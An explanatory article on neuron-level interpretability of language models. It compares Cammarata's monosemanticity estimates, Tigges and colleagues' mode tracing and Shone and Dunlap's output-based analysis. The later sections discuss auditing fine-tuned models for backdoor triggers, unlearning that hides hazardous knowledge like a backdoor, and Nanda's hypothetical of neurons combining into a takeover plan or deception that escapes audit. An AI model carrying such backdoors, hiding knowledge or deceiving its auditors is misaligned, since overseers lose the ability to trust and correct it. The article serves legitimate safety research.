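| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.3 |

The gate determines whether the neuron responds, and the sign of u mostly determines which pole is active. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the two poles push the model in opposite directions. It therefore makes sense to explain them separately, as Transluce did for Llama in 2024.

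In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The percentages depend on how weak an activation the auditor counts. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to people connected with him and to MAGA hats. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Whether these neurons have one job or several depends on that cutoff and on how broadly the auditor defines "one job". Cammarata studied small samples more closely and, counting only strong activations, estimates that about 97% of the neurons in them aren't arbitrary mixtures.

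The audit tool can also report functions that a neuron doesn't have. It interpreted each activation using only the preceding text, so it listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron. In many of those cases, the activation reflected a prediction that "boat" would be the next word. The tool was explaining the neuron's output by its input, the same mistake that made labels in older dictionaries unreliable for steering.

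Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact score. He once took it out of the essay, but early reviewers felt lost without a number.

### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% aren't a trend

Cammarata contrasts the 90% with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project could interpret by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, took a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and judged that about 70% have just one main meaning.

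| Figure | Subject model | Units | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | Neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict well from its own explanation |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | Neurons with one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Poles | Poles with one main job |

As thezvi notes, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The first row comes from a test of prediction. About 1.5% of the explanations had simulation scores above 0.718, so 1.7% corresponds to a cut-off of roughly 0.7. The other two rows come from judgments about how many things a unit responds to.

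A neuron can easily pass the second kind of test and fail the first. One of Cammarata's examples tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. A person could recognize that single meaning in a paragraph, but a scorer would have to guess whether the activation peaks at the price, the brand name or the word "better", and could get a low correlation even with a perfect description.

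The 1.7% and 70% figures are for the same subject model, and randomly sampling 500 neurons adds an uncertainty of only about four percentage points in each direction. But the explainer and the standard both changed. Their effects could be separated by running the 2023 simulation test on the new descriptions of those 500 neurons and applying the one-meaning standard to GPT-4's old descriptions. If the new descriptions also predicted activations much better, the low scores of 2023 would have been mostly due to GPT-4.

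The move from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-32B also changes what counts as a unit. If a neuron's positive and negative poles each had an independent 90% chance of having one main role, both would have one in only 81% of neurons, and even then the two roles could be unrelated. GPT-2 XL neurons mostly avoid this problem because their activation function hardly allows negative values.

### Modes, and activations the model can do without

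Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them as control flow. On this view, the useful question is "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out," and the companion paper turns this idea into a method.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. They did this in many contexts and grouped the resulting small circuits into modes. Two texts belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both, even if the texts look different.

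Most of the neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. The rest had a few modes. One neuron's main mode is about Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes, possibly because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". A description that mentions only Colorado is wrong for text about tornadoes. Weighting modes by their overall causal effect gives little importance to rare ones, so it is the wrong weighting for an auditor looking for rare bad behavior.

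To find out which activations matter, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations each time the model computed its predictions for a text. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss was 2.00 before, the perplexity would rise from 7.4 to 7.8.

This supports the practice of explaining neurons from their stronger activations, which researchers had followed for years with little evidence that it was safe. But a percentage change in loss is hard to judge. Gao and colleagues had found that a dictionary for GPT-4 that looked nearly complete by one measure still undid the benefit of 90% of the training compute. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so it can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues looked at reasoning separately and restored it with what they call double-negative activations, presumably those in which the gate and the up value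 are both negative. Such activations tend to be small, as in the last row of the table of gates. If reasoning depends on them, some weak activations matter more than the 2.9% suggests.

### Descriptions by agents, and three tests

Research agents wrote the descriptions for the companion paper by running experiments on the neurons, much as MAIA had done for image networks. Tigges and colleagues then tested whether another model could use the descriptions.

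In the detection test, a judge model uses a neuron's description to predict whether a passage activates the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. If half the passages activate the neuron, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Comparing against random text makes the test easy. The description "western US states" would do almost as well as "Colorado" for the Colorado neuron, because hardly any random passages mention Utah or Wyoming. Hard negatives, passages that nearly fit the description, would distinguish the two. The 95% figure shows that a description is about the right subject, but not whether it is too broad or too narrow.

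**Simulation.** A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers remove the neuron from the subject model, put the predicted activations in its place, and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

score = damage repaired by the predictions / damage that could be repaired at best

The result was 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron did 100 units of damage and at most 90 could be repaired, predictions that repaired 66 units would score 66/90, or 73%, although they would repair only 66% of the total damage.

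OpenAI's 2023 ablation score also put predicted activations into the running model, but its baseline was the neuron's average activation, and it covered weak activations as well as strong ones. The two scores therefore aren't comparable. The newer test improves on correlation by counting an error only as much as it affects the model's output. Like the older score, though, it tests only predictions about when the neuron activates, not claims about the neuron's effect on the output.

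Repairing the damage from one neuron is also much easier than replacing many at once. Small errors in the predictions for each neuron could add up across a layer or partly cancel, and the score for single neurons doesn't show which would happen.

To test a neuron's description, a model reads it and writes text meant to activate the neuron. Such texts activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is unlikely to happen by accident, so it is good evidence that the description captures something the neuron responds to. Researchers usually work in the opposite order, finding the top-activating examples first and then describing them.

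It doesn't test whether the description is complete. A text full of references to Colorado might well produce a record activation in the Colorado neuron without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. Detection on a sample of all the texts that activate the neuron is the better test for a description that is too narrow.

Strong activations account for most of the results in all three tests. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and these are also the activations the team can describe most precisely. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

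### What a neuron writes to the output

On November 23, 2026, two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program focused on neurons' outputs. In the first, Shone and Dunlap study what each neuron adds to the residual stream and treat the inputs that activate it as secondary. They interpret a neuron's output vector with a tool called the J-lens, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

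Goodfire found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases it sampled. The Llama neuron that adds "John" in texts about both passwords and scripture does not do this. When its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so in practice the neuron subtracts its output vector, and subtracting it promotes "John".

The 1% is a share of cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, and the two figures also come from different questions. The "John" neuron has two meanings if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output. Judging by outputs makes sense for learning what a neuron does to the model's answer. But it removes much of the original puzzle by definition, because a neuron can respond to any number of unrelated things and still count as having one meaning if its output is the same each time.

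Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing in different layers. When they moved outputs between layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. If the new result holds more widely, researchers could compare them directly.

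In 2023, Huang and colleagues swapped the activations of single GPT-2 XL neurons and never changed the model's answer. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Their third finding is that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons that can still be interpreted individually.

### Neurons as detectors and steering tools

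In the second post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens results. They then used these neurons' activations to detect harmful text in open-weight models, without labeled examples.

The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Google DeepMind found something similar for dictionary features in 2025. Both neurons and dictionaries are more useful when nobody has collected labeled examples yet, but only dictionaries have to be trained separately.

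For steering, a researcher adds a neuron's output vector to the residual stream to change the model's behavior. Neuron vectors did about as well as trained methods. This result is more impressive than the detection result, and it makes sense if neuron vectors already influence the model's output.

Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. The method compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Shone and Dunlap applied it to models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and to models whose narrow training had made them misbehave more broadly. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Researchers could therefore reuse their descriptions of the original model's neurons, whereas a dictionary trained on the original model might fit the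 fine-tuned one less well.

They also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. This would be hard to detect from the models' answers alone, since a model can fail the same questions whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

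### Objections to the clean-neuron claim

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability," according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

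Nanda could count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two meanings of the "iy" neuron, while Cammarata counts them as one main job with an offshoot. They could agree on every activation and still count differently. Cammarata grants that the number depends on the definition, but argues that why things share a neuron matters more. This is a reasonable answer if he can show that the groupings follow a pattern. It is less helpful to someone who has read that 90% of poles have one main job and wants to know how often a one-line description will be misleading.

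Nanda also worries that explanations of neurons may be incomplete, Hindustan Times reported. Explaining some of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing that nothing is missing. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The descriptions of both neurons could be correct, but neither would mention this.

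Even without such combinations, the unexplained 2–4% is a lot of neurons. In a model with a million poles, it would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles. If a network had learned to deceive, an auditor couldn't rule out that it used those poles, though it would not have to.

In the extracts that thezvi quotes, Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbors could be doing, as each solved word in a crossword limits the rest. He therefore thinks that it may be easier to understand a whole network than only the parts one cares about, and that "deception" is probably many smaller mechanisms that researchers will have to examine, rather than one thing. He calls the strongest version of this hope, that studying neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

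The circuit tracing in the companion paper partly addresses this, because it examines what neurons do together. It also partly answers an objection, reported by Head Topics, that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits. But Tigges and colleagues trace circuits to describe single neurons. Nanda's pair of neurons would require the reverse, starting from a harmful behavior and finding every combination of neurons that could produce it.
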